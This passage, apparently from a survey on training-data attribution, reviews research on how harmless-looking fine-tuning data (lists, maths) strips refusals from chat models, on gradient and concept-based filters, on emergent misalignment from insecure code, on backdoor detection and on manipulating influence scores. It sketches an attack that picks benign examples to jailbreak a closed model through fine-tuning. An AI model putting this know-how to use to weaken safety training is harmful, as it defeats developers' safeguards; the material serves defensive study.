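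He, Xia and Henderson showed in *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) that a small part of such data can do a lot of harm. They started from Llama 2 7B Chat, which complied with none of their 520 harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on examples from Alpaca and Dolly, two open collections of instructions and answers, after removing anything openly harmful. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model then fulfilled, as judged by GPT-3.5 and averaged over five runs.

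| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 examples chosen by gradient | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| 100 examples chosen by internal representation | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| Whole data set | 34.6 | 44.8 |

Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples gave a rate of 65.8 per cent, so the worst harmless-looking examples did about as much damage. Comparing internal representations worked best on Alpaca, but He and colleagues found gradients more reliable across data sets. On a set of school maths problems, the representation ranking was reversed. The 100 examples ranked most dangerous gave a rate of 18.3 per cent, compared with 47.3 per cent for the 100 ranked safest.

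### Scoring examples against unsafe answers

The gradient method scores each example by taking the dot product of its gradient, $g(z)$, with the gradient of a harmful answer. The larger the score, the more training on the example should raise the probability of that answer. The method is TracIn with only one checkpoint, the model before fine-tuning, so a defender can calculate the scores before training starts.

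He et al. scaled every gradient to the same magnitude because short answers otherwise dominated the ranking. They also used only the first ten tokens of each answer, since a model usually starts to refuse or help within its first few words.

Even so, similarity to harmful answers was a poor guide by itself. When they used the average gradient of ten harmful answers as the target, the 100 highest-ranked Dolly examples gave an attack success rate of 4.9 per cent and the 100 lowest-ranked gave 47.9 per cent. They fixed this by adding a second target, the average gradient of safe answers to the same ten requests:

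$$\text{score}(z) = g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}.$$

A made-up example shows why subtracting the score against safe answers can help. Suppose a gradient has only two components, one for the topic and one for complying instead of refusing. The harmful answers have an average gradient of (1, 0.3), and the safe answers (1, −0.3). Against the harmful answers alone, a training example about crime that encourages refusal, with the gradient (0.9, −0.4), scores 0.78, while a harmless list that encourages compliance, with the gradient (0.1, 0.9), scores 0.37. After the subtraction, the scores are −0.24 and 0.54, so the list that encourages compliance correctly ranks higher. The sentence pairs that Sindlinger and colleagues use cancel out shared content in the same way.

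With both targets, the highest-ranked Dolly examples gave a rate of 53.3 per cent and the lowest-ranked gave 17.5 per cent. On Alpaca, the rates were 66.5 and 3.8 per cent.

### Lists and sums

Many of the damaging examples had a similar format. When the ten harmful answers concerned illegal activities, 45 of the top 100 Alpaca examples asked for a list. When they were hate speech, 32 of the top 100 were maths or unit conversions. To check these patterns, He and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 random list examples, which gave an attack success rate of 39.4 per cent, and on 100 random maths examples, which gave 56.3 per cent.

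They also took 100 random examples and rewrote the answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. The rate rose from 13.0 to 55.5 per cent. This test gives better evidence than the other two because the content of the answers stayed the same. The rise may be because a chat model's safety depends heavily on the first few words of its answer, and a model that has learned to open with "1." is less likely to open with an apology.

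A defender might hope to keep the useful maths examples and drop the dangerous ones. He et al. tried this with the school maths problems. Training on a random 100 gave an attack success rate of 41.0 per cent, while training on the 100 that the gradient method ranked as safest gave 19.4 per cent. Maths accuracy rose from 18.4 to 21.0 per cent with the random examples and only to 19.2 per cent with the safest ones, though He et al. describe the scores as similar. Training on the safest examples may have weakened safety less but also improved maths less, though differences of this size could be due to chance.

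Lists also ranked near the top for influence in openly harmful data. *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) contains 585 requests on seven subjects, including propaganda, surveillance and war crimes. Pandey and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmful examples and used EK-FAC to trace its answers to 70 of the requests. A numbered guide to starting a conspiracy movement was highly influential across all seven subjects, and other top examples described ordinary crimes. But the guide may rank high for so many different requests simply because it has a large gradient. Pandey and colleagues don't report removing it and retraining, so its role in those answers is unproven.

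### Filtering a data set of almost a million examples

Reddy and colleagues applied gradient scoring to Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning collection, and released the filtered version as SafeTulu. They worked in four steps:

1. Compute a compressed gradient for each of the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3 and for 43,469 unsafe answers from another data set, SafeRLHF.
2. Group the unsafe answers into clusters, and score each training example by its similarity to the average gradient of the nearest cluster.
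3. Remove the highest-scoring 20 per cent, or about 188,000 examples.
4. Fine-tune several models on the rest and try to jailbreak them.

To make the first step practical, they simplified LoRIF by leaving out its curvature correction and using only the last four blocks of the network. They also computed the gradients on a very small model, Qwen 3 0.6B. Processing all of Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight graphics processors. Since LoRIF stores the gradient for each layer $\ell$ as one column $u_\ell$ and one row $v_\ell$, the similarity of training example $z$ and unsafe answer $t$ is

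$$s(z,t)=\sum_\ell \big(u_\ell(z)\cdot u_\ell(t)\big)\big(v_\ell(z)\cdot v_\ell(t)\big).$$

The main test was a jailbreak called GCG, which adds a string of characters to a harmful request and uses the model's gradients to adjust the string until the model is likely to comply. The table compares the attack's success rate, in per cent, after fine-tuning on all of Tulu 3 and on four versions of it, each with a fifth of the data removed by a different method. The AI judge, Qwen 3 8B, rated how unsafe each example was from 0 to 5.

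| Model | All data | Random removal | AI judge | He and colleagues' method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

Reddy and colleagues report a reduction of up to 22 per cent, which is the relative drop for Qwen. Its rate fell by 10.7 percentage points, and those of the other two small models fell by 7.7 and 7.0 points. SafeTulu also lowered the success rate of ActorBreaker by 3 to 7 points. ActorBreaker is an attack that starts a conversation with innocent questions and gradually steers it towards a harmful request. Scores on maths, coding and general knowledge stayed about the same.

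The three training runs behind each figure agreed closely enough that the GCG results are unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison has no figures for the models before fine-tuning, so it can't show how much of the damage the filter prevented.

The AI judge was also a weaker baseline than it could have been. It had only six possible scores, so Reddy and colleagues broke ties at random to remove exactly 20 per cent of the data. Filtering with the judge removed between 15.4 and 15.7 per cent of each of seven very different parts of Tulu 3, including maths problems, coding tasks and questions about tables, probably because most of those examples had the same score and were chosen at random. When Reddy and colleagues removed only 10 per cent of the data, the judge's result on Llama 3.2 1B improved from 39.0 to 35.0 per cent, but the gradient filter's best result was still better, at 30.3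 per cent.

Their version of He and colleagues' method may also have been at a disadvantage. It averaged gradients over every kind of harm in SafeRLHF, whereas the original used ten examples of one kind, partly to limit noise in the average.

Removing more data isn't always safer. When the gradient filter removed 40 per cent of the data, the attack success rate on Llama 3.2 1B went back up to 39.0 per cent, slightly above the rate with no filtering. A defender therefore has to try several cutoffs, and should test the chosen one with attacks that weren't used to choose it.

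### What the filter removed

Reddy and colleagues compared the words in the removed and retained examples from each part of Tulu 3. In one collection of maths problems, where a model writes and runs code to find the answer, error messages from failed runs were 1.71 times as common in the removed examples as in the retained ones. In another, the filter tended to remove word problems solved through a series of arithmetic steps and keep those solved by setting up equations. The filter was also more likely to remove requests to "write a Python function" and conversations in English.

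They suggest that direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately, and that longer reasoning does this less. This would fit the earlier findings about lists, but it doesn't fit a collection of coding examples, where the filter tended to remove general discussions of software design and keep answers that contained working code. Length doesn't explain the pattern either, because the removed examples were clearly shorter in only six of the eleven largest parts of the data.

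Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and don't claim that any of them causes the loss of safety. A direct test would be to remove only the examples with failed code, retrain, and see whether the model becomes harder to jailbreak.

The filter also removed about 40 per cent of the examples in two collections meant to make models safer. One removed example was a one-sentence refusal to help someone share illegal pornography. SafeTulu's scores measure similarity to unsafe answers and don't subtract similarity to safe ones, so a refusal may score high because it concerns the same subject as an unsafe answer. The models still became harder to jailbreak, but a developer would want to read the removed safety examples before discarding them.

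### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training data can also make a model misbehave on subjects the data doesn't cover, an effect usually called emergent misalignment. Researchers first saw this after fine-tuning models to write code with security holes. The models then gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to programming, while models trained on secure code did not.

Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients can link a model's misaligned answers to the insecure code it trained on. They collected clearly misaligned answers from two models, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral, that had each trained on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then scored those examples, and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code, by how similar their gradients were to those of the misaligned answers. The AUC for distinguishing insecure from secure code by these scores was 0.604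 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral.

Before fine-tuning on insecure code, the same two models gave AUCs of only 0.552 and 0.431. On this evidence, the method might help explain why a model has become misaligned, but it couldn't have screened the code beforehand. Part of the increase in AUC after fine-tuning may also have occurred because the models had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, and a model's gradients can differ between text it has learned and text it hasn't. Scoring insecure code that the models had never seen would show how much this matters.

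Paulo and colleagues retrained models to check their influence scores. In their career-advice experiment, described earlier, removing the most influential fifth of 5,900 examples cut the misalignment rate from about 45 to 40 per cent, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55. The increase is surprising because every example contained bad advice. Perhaps the milder examples dilute the effect of the worst ones.

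The examples make this plausible. One of the most influential was advice to a customer service worker to explain a career break by claiming to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential was advice to an engineer with 14 years of experience to take a free beginners' course.

Filtering out a fifth of the data has a limited effect because the rest is more than enough to misalign the model. Training on a random 5 per cent, or about 300 examples, did slightly more damage than training on everything. With the most influential 5 per cent, the rate reached about 60 per cent in some cases, compared with about 20 per cent for a different 5 per cent. So a low influence score doesn't mean an example is harmless.

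Some of the difference comes from how well each example teaches the narrow task. A model trained on the least influential fifth also gave bad career advice less often, with the rate falling from about 95 per cent to just under 80. Paulo and colleagues found that clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to have higher influence scores, but choosing data by those qualities changed the models less than choosing it by influence.

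### Scoring data against a concept

Influence analysis can rank a training example high just because it shares an answer's topic or tone. *Concept Influence* describes a model that answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food.

The proposed remedy is to replace the gradient of the answer's loss with the gradient of a concept. A concept here is a direction $v$ in the activations $a$ of one layer, such as a direction for "evil" behaviour. The score of training example $z$ is

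$$-\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x_{\text{test}})\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z),$$

which is positive when more weight on $z$ would strengthen the concept. For the answer about revenge, this method instead pointed to data about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

The calculation takes as long as an ordinary influence function, but *Concept Influence* also derives two faster approximations. If we ignore curvature and the way that examples share parameters, all that remains is how strongly training on $z$ pushes the activations along $v$. That push is roughly the difference between the activations for the training answer $y$ and for the answer $y'$ that the model would have given anyway:

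$$v\cdot\big(a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big).$$

This score is called the projection difference. The vector filter is simpler still, because it drops the second term and the model doesn't have to write its own answer. For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the Hessian. The projection difference took 142 seconds and the vector filter took 57.

The tests used four data sets in which half the examples had faults such as dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to maths problems. On Qwen 2.5 7B, removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced evil behaviour most effectively in all four. The vector filter did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes. The projection difference worked best at reducing flattery on two of the data sets.

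The vector filter did better on real data, a collection of conversations in which 2 to 3 per cent of the messages were toxic. Training on the whole collection raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 per cent that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The evil score was low even without filtering, however.

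In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use almost the same formula as the projection difference, with a direction for compliance. To find the direction, they take 100 harmful requests and subtract the average activations for refusals from the average for harmful answers. They chose compliance because, after models were fine-tuned on harmless data, their activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones but had moved towards compliance.

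In DataShield's tests, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples from Alpaca raised the success rate of harmful requests from 11.0 to 61.8 per cent. Removing the fifth of the examples that each filter ranked worst lowered the rate to 52.0 per cent with He and colleagues' gradient method and 32.5 per cent with DataShield. With Dolly as the training data, the rate was 80.5 per cent without filtering, 71.5 per cent with the gradient method and 47.0 per cent with DataShield. DataShield was clearly better, but it still left the model about three to four times as likely to comply with harmful requests as before fine-tuning. Reddy and colleagues didn't include DataShield in their comparison, so it is unclear whether their filter or DataShield works better.

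### Whether scores carry over to other models

A defender can save a lot of computation by scoring data on a small model and using the results to train a larger one. SafeTulu's scores came from a model with 0.6 billion parameters and still helped a Llama model with 8 billion. He and colleagues also found that the Alpaca examples they had selected using Llama 2 7B's gradients made other models less safe. Attack success rates were higher with these examples than with random ones, at 61.8 versus 28.8 per cent for Llama 2 13B, 43.3 versus 25.9 for Llama 3 8B and 48.8 versus 34.2 for Gemma 7B.

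Scores for emergent misalignment carry over less well between models. Paulo and colleagues compared how different models ranked the same bad advice. For advice about cars, most pairs of models had a rank correlation between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering with another model's scores still worked to some extent, but usually less well than filtering with the model's own. Using scores from a model in the same family didn't reliably help.

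With insecure code, the result depended on which model supplied the gradients. When Reddy and colleagues used the fine-tuned Mistral model to compute gradients for Qwen's misaligned answers, the AUC fell only from 0.865 to 0.832. When they used the fine-tuned Qwen model for Mistral's answers, the AUC fell from 0.604 to 0.247. That ranking is mostly backwards, so a defender who removed the top half would discard more secure code than insecure.

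Reddy and colleagues suggest that a general loss of safety leaves a similar signal in many models, while the link between insecure code and hostile conversation is more specific to each model. The list experiment supports the first claim, since a tendency to start answers with "1." could replace a refusal in almost any chat model.

Scores that carry over from one model to another are also useful to an attacker. Someone could use an open model to choose 100 harmless-looking examples, then upload them to a company that offers fine-tuning of its own closed model. A content filter would probably let them through. He et al. tested only open models, so it is uncertain how well this would work on a closed one. Sindlinger et al. warn that someone could also use influence scores to decide which data to ask a developer to delete. A malicious request might target the examples that do most to keep a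 model safe.

### Influence scores and content classifiers

A content classifier needs much less computation than influence analysis, so defenders need to know when influence analysis is worth the extra computation. Paulo and colleagues compared EK-FAC with WildGuard, a model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers. When all the training examples were bad advice, WildGuard correctly rated them all as harmful. Its ranking also partly identified the more damaging ones, since training on only the examples it ranked most harmful produced a more misaligned model than training on only those it ranked least harmful. But it was a weaker filter than EK-FAC. Removing the fifth of examples it ranked most harmful didn't significantly change the misalignment rate, and removing the fifth it ranked least harmful raised the rate only from about 45 to 47 per cent.

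The more realistic test mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice. WildGuard told them apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet when Paulo and colleagues removed the top fifth of each ranking and retrained, the models filtered with EK-FAC were slightly less misaligned. About 4 per cent of what EK-FAC removed was good advice, compared with none of what WildGuard removed, but EK-FAC made up for those mistakes by finding bad advice that did more damage. A filter's accuracy at labelling examples therefore doesn't fully predict how much it will improve the model.

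The difference was small, though, and a defender with openly bad data could reasonably use the classifier alone. Harmless-looking data is harder for both methods. Zhang and colleagues ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly with several methods, including the classifier Llama Guard. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 examples that each method ranked most dangerous or safest. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards.

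| Ranking method | Alpaca: most dangerous | Alpaca: safest | Dolly: most dangerous | Dolly: safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 43.8 | 18.8 | 82.5 | 66.8 |
| He and colleagues' gradients | 51.3 | 30.0 | 79.3 | 55.5 |
| DataShield | 63.8 | 1.5 | 91.0 | 2.0 |

A random selection of 1,000 examples gave a rate of about 37 per cent on each data set. On Dolly, the examples that Llama Guard and the gradient method ranked as safest did more damage than random ones, so both methods could find dangerous examples but not safe ones. The gradient method had no clear advantage over Llama Guard here, which suggests that the choice of target and the part of the answer it covers matter as much as using gradients.

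## Checking a finding and protecting the audit

The direct way to check an influence ranking is to take out the flagged examples and train again. A defender should do this before deleting examples for good or changing a deployed model:

1. Decide in advance which behaviour to measure, how many examples to remove, and how large an improvement would justify acting.
2. Remove the flagged examples and retrain with several random seeds.
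3. Retrain after removing the same number of random examples, and again after removing the examples that a simple content filter ranks worst.
4. Compare the models on inputs that played no part in computing the scores, then check their accuracy on ordinary inputs.

If the defender suspects a backdoor, the new inputs in the fourth step should be other prompts or images that contain the trigger. If the problem is jailbreaking, the inputs should include new attacks.

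Random removal shows how much of the change comes from having less data. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) applies this control to image generators. Removing random training images made the regenerated outputs about 2 to 3 per cent less similar to the originals. The paper also notes that a method can reliably beat random removal while changing the images very little, so a defender should report the size of an effect as well as its reliability.

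*Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) describes a similar test in more detail. The test takes 20 generated images and removes the 2 per cent of the training data ranked most influential for each, up to 40 per cent in total. A model retrained on the remaining data then generates the images again from the same random seeds. The test runs six times with different starting networks.

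Comparing influence analysis with the content filter shows whether the analysis was worth the computation. In the bad-advice experiments, a classifier did almost as well as influence scores once the data also included good advice.

| Result of retraining | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Removing the flagged examples works better than either control | Remove them, and look for more from the same source |
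| It works better than random removal but no better than the filter | Use the filter |
| It works no better than random removal | Look for near-copies before clearing the examples |
| The behaviour improves but accuracy falls for a small group | Relabel examples or collect more for that group |

A failed test doesn't show that the flagged examples are harmless, because the ranking may have missed others that teach the same thing. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) names redundancy as one cause of poor attribution in language models. It also distinguishes tests that retrain models from tests that check whether a method ranks known examples first. A detector that finds planted poison in a benchmark has passed only the second kind of test.

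### How many training runs to use

Because training results vary between seeds, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) treats them as a probability distribution and examines how removing an example would change that distribution. For instance, removal might make a model's behaviour more variable without changing the average.

Suppose an attack's success rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across seeds. With three runs for each data set, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 4 points, so a 5-point improvement could easily be due to chance. With twelve runs each, the standard error falls to about 2 points.

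Pairing the runs can reduce this noise. Li and colleagues did this when they tested LoRIF by removing single examples, which took 2,550 training runs. All runs with the same seed had the same starting parameters and data order, and removing an example left the other batches unchanged. Before computing any scores, they also randomly chose which examples to remove, so the test wasn't limited to examples the method had ranked highly.

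Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much seeds matter when testers use the linear datamodeling score. They divided the variance caused by the seed by the variance caused by the choice of training subset. This ratio, $\lambda$, was 3.43 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, but only 0.19 and 0.39 for two language tasks. If testers average $R$ runs per subset, the measured correlation is

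$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

An estimator can get a low score because the reference is noisy. On CIFAR-10, even a perfect estimator would show a correlation of only 0.48 if the reference used one run per subset, and 0.77 if it used five. On the language task with the least noise, a perfect estimator would show 0.92 with one run per subset.

Vary and colleagues correct for this by training two models per subset and using the differences between them to estimate the noise. This let them reproduce the standard five-seed score with two to five times fewer training runs. The correction helps a defender choose an estimator, but the defender still has to remove the suspect training data to find out what it does.

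### When retraining is too costly

If the suspect data entered during fine-tuning, the defender can repeat only that stage, starting from a copy of the model saved beforehand. The defender can also run the test on a smaller model, though influence rankings don't always carry over between models.

Retraining only the last layer is a poor shortcut. Feldman and Zhang (2020) tried this on CIFAR-100 in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, using features from a network already trained on all the data. The method failed completely to detect memorised examples and gave much worse influence estimates. They conclude that most memorisation happens in the deeper layers, which this shortcut does not retrain.

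A defender who can't retrain should treat the ranking as a list of leads. They can read the examples, trace where they came from, and leave the most suspicious ones out of the next scheduled training run. Keeping a copy of those examples makes the decision easy to reverse. Meanwhile, a filter on the deployed model's inputs or outputs may block the unwanted behaviour.

### Why most flagged examples can be clean

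Even a very accurate detector raises many false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose a data set of 1,000,000 examples contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough to plant a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A detector catches 99 per cent of the poison and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the clean data:

- Poisoned examples flagged: 0.99 × 250 ≈ 248
- Clean examples flagged: 0.001 × 999,750 ≈ 1,000

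The detector flags about 1,250 examples, and only one in five of them is poisoned. Catching all 250 poisoned examples would leave that share at 20 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would raise it to 71 per cent. A defender therefore gains far more from reducing false alarms than from finding the last few poisoned examples.

A second check that keeps 90 per cent of the flagged poison and only 5 per cent of the flagged clean examples would leave about 223 poisoned and 50 clean examples, assuming the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two influence estimators that both give outliers high scores would probably flag many of the same clean examples, whereas checking who submitted each example uses different information.

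The number of flags is also weak evidence of an attack. The same detector would flag 1,000 examples in a data set with no poison, and 1,250 if its false-alarm rate were really 0.125 per cent. The problem gets worse in larger data sets if attackers need a roughly constant number of documents. Among a billion documents, the detector would flag about a million, and only one in 4,000 of those would be poisoned.

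Deleting all 1,250 flagged examples could harm the model, even though the 1,000 clean ones among them make up only 0.1 per cent of the data. A detector based on influence flags the examples the model depends on most, and some of the clean ones may be the only examples of their kind.

### Rare examples that a model needs

Feldman and Zhang studied how much image classifiers depend on such examples. They define memorisation as the difference an example makes to the model's chance of classifying that same example correctly:

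$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ in the data}]-\Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ left out}].$$

This is self-influence measured in accuracy instead of loss. To estimate it for ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70 per cent of the data. For each image, they compared the models trained on it with those that weren't.

About 32 per cent of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, even though they included outliers and images with wrong labels.

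Feldman and Zhang then looked for memorised training images that raised the chance of a correct answer on some test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,462 test images affected in this way, about 3 per cent of the test set. For 1,298 of them, only one training image had such a large effect. In most cases the two images looked alike, so the model seems to have learned something sensible from a single example of an unusual view or variety.

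High influence doesn't show malice, because a poisoned example and the only photograph of a rare breed can both have a large effect on a few predictions and little effect on the rest. Feldman and Zhang attribute this to the long tail of rare cases in natural data, where a training algorithm can't reliably distinguish useful examples from useless ones. A person can often tell them apart by checking whether the label is right and the source is credible.

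Overall accuracy can hide the harm done by deleting rare examples. If a group makes up 50 of 10,000 test inputs and accuracy on it falls from 90 to 40 per cent, overall accuracy falls by only 0.25 points. The defender should therefore measure accuracy separately for small groups, including those that appear often among the flagged examples. If the test set has too few members of a group, the defender has to collect more before the retraining check can detect harm to that group.

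### When the model's trainer is dishonest

Defenders can't always trust influence scores. Attackers can try to keep poison low in the ranking, as in the tests of GAS, and people can also manipulate the scores for money or to mislead an auditor.

*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) considers a dishonest party who trains the model. This party can choose parameters that produce the influence ranking it wants, but can't change the training data, the test set or the influence calculation. For example, if a buyer pays for data according to its influence, the trainer could collude with a seller to make the seller's examples look more valuable.

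They tested this on logistic regression models that classify images using features from a pretrained network. For each of three data sets, they tried to move 50 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, to the top of the ranking. They succeeded for 64 to 88 per cent of the examples while lowering the model's accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. Giving the chosen example more weight in training never worked within that limit.

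In a second test, the influence scores set each example's weight in training another model, which was supposed to treat groups fairly. Manipulating the first model changed the second model's fairness gap by up to 16 per cent, with similar accuracy. The first model's predicted classes stayed the same, so an accuracy test couldn't have detected the manipulation.

Such attacks are possible because models can make nearly the same predictions while depending on different training examples. Yadav and colleagues prove that the attacks can't always succeed, because in some data sets no logistic regression model can place a particular example near the top of the influence ranking. Their experiments don't cover large neural networks or attempts to hide poisoned examples, so it is unclear how well a supplier could conceal a backdoor this way.

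They suggest two defences but test neither:

- **Proof of training.** The trainer supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that they followed the agreed procedure, without revealing the data.
- **A check for a minimum.** The auditor checks that the parameters are at a local minimum of the training loss, as influence functions assume. This suits logistic regression better than neural networks, which even honest developers rarely train to a minimum.

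A trainer who invented the scores would be easier to catch. True influence scores for a model of this kind follow a regular pattern across test inputs, and Yadav and colleagues show that an auditor can check for this pattern with a limited number of queries and without the training data. An auditor who has the data can train another copy of the model and compute the scores on that, rather than rely on the supplied parameters.

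### When a data contributor is dishonest

In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, the attacker supplies data but doesn't control training. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) imagine a developer who updates a model regularly and pays contributors whenever their examples rank among the 100 most influential for a validation input. In most of the tests, the attacker supplies about 1 per cent of the data. The attacker can make only small changes to real examples, and can't see the other contributors' data, the model's parameters or the influence scores.

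Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker. The first knew how the developer trained the model and had access to similar data, and raised their share of the payments to between 2.06 and 4.56 times its original level. The second could only query an earlier version of the model, and raised their share to between 1.85 and 6.44 times its original level. In the most successful case, a contributor with 1 per cent of the data increased their share of the payments from 1 to 6.3 per cent.

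Random changes of the same size had little effect on the payment share for handwritten digits but raised it by about a third on CIFAR-10. The attacks also worked against three ways of measuring influence, so switching estimators may not help. The attacks work partly because outliers tend to have high influence, as Cook's work on regression showed, and a small change can turn an ordinary example into an outlier for the model.

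Wang and colleagues tested two changes to the developer's procedure: training on cropped and shifted copies of the images, and paying only for influence on correct predictions. Neither reliably weakened the attacks, and the attacker's share of the payments still at least doubled in both cases. The researchers don't offer a defence of their own.

Federated learning has a similar problem. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) let one of ten participants add synthetic data to its local training. The participant's contribution ranking rose from last to between second and seventh. A standard filter for unusual updates found the attacker at most 2 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. Gao and colleagues know of no defence designed for this attack.

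The paper says the attack preserves accuracy, but accuracy changed by between −4.4 and +7.1 percentage points in its main tests. The synthetic data covered classes the participant had lacked, so some of the increase in the participant's score may have been deserved. Manipulation is hard to tell from a useful contribution when any improvement to the model raises the score.

A contributor can deliberately make examples look influential. In a security audit, a defender with time to inspect only the top 100 examples could spend all of it on one contributor's harmless data. Grouping the flagged examples by source, and limiting how many from each source go on the inspection list, would reduce this risk.

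### What self-influence can reveal about people

Influence scores can also enable membership inference, which means determining whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model predicts how patients with a certain disease respond to a drug, knowing that someone's record was in the data reveals that they have the disease.

Cohen and Giryes, in *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions*, assume an attacker who has the model's parameters and the record in question. Once a network has fitted a training record, the record's self-influence is usually close to zero, while scores for records it hasn't seen can be extreme. (When a defender uses self-influence to look for wrong labels, by contrast, all the records compared are in the training data.)

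The table shows their results for networks trained on 100 to 25,000 images. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on records in the training data and the accuracy on records outside it, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Data set | Range of balanced accuracy | With 25,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78–99% | 78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 95–100% | 95% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 96–100% | 96% |

The reliability of an identification also depends on the base rate, which is the share of candidate records that were in the training data. For the CIFAR-10 network with 25,000 training images, the attack recognised every training image but also wrongly identified 45 per cent of the other images as training data. If only one in 100 candidate records were in the training data, about one in 45 of the attack's identifications would be correct. The attack on CIFAR-100 wrongly identified far fewer images.

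Differential privacy formally limits how much any one record can change the probability of a result. When Cohen and Giryes trained networks with it, the attack's balanced accuracy fell to between 52 and 53 per cent. The networks also became significantly less accurate, even though the privacy guarantee was weak.

### Publishing influence scores

Publishing scores could give this kind of information to people who don't have the model's parameters. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, warn that a score can reveal that a record was in the training data, was rare, or was unusually influential. The people most exposed may therefore be those whose records the model had to memorise.

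Adding enough noise to protect everyone tends to make the influence scores useless, because the noise has to hide the largest possible effect of any record. In one small network, most scores were around 0.00001, but a few were around 10. Fu and colleagues found that even after capping the scores, the noise would exceed the typical score.

Training the model with differential privacy works better for some uses of influence analysis than for others. Fu and colleagues found that self-influence could still detect wrong labels with only a slight loss of accuracy. Lists of the 100 most influential examples changed much more, and only about half their entries matched those from a model trained without the added noise. If the model is trained this way, a company can give each person the TracIn score for their own record without revealing much about anyone else's. That guarantee doesn't cover publishing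 everyone's scores, because computing them all requires using the private records again.

A developer can usually explain an audit without publishing individual scores. It can report how many examples it removed, why it removed them, and how the model's behaviour changed. It can also let an outside auditor see the scores under a confidentiality agreement.

Even scores for public data can leak private information if the developer used private records as the test inputs. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of a small private data set to choose which public data to train on. Someone who already had a private record could infer from the published scores whether the developer had used it, even though the model never trained on it. With scores based on TRAK, averaging over many private records gave some protection, but small sets remained highly vulnerable.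 A company that traces a handful of confidential incident reports to public training documents should therefore keep the resulting scores private too.
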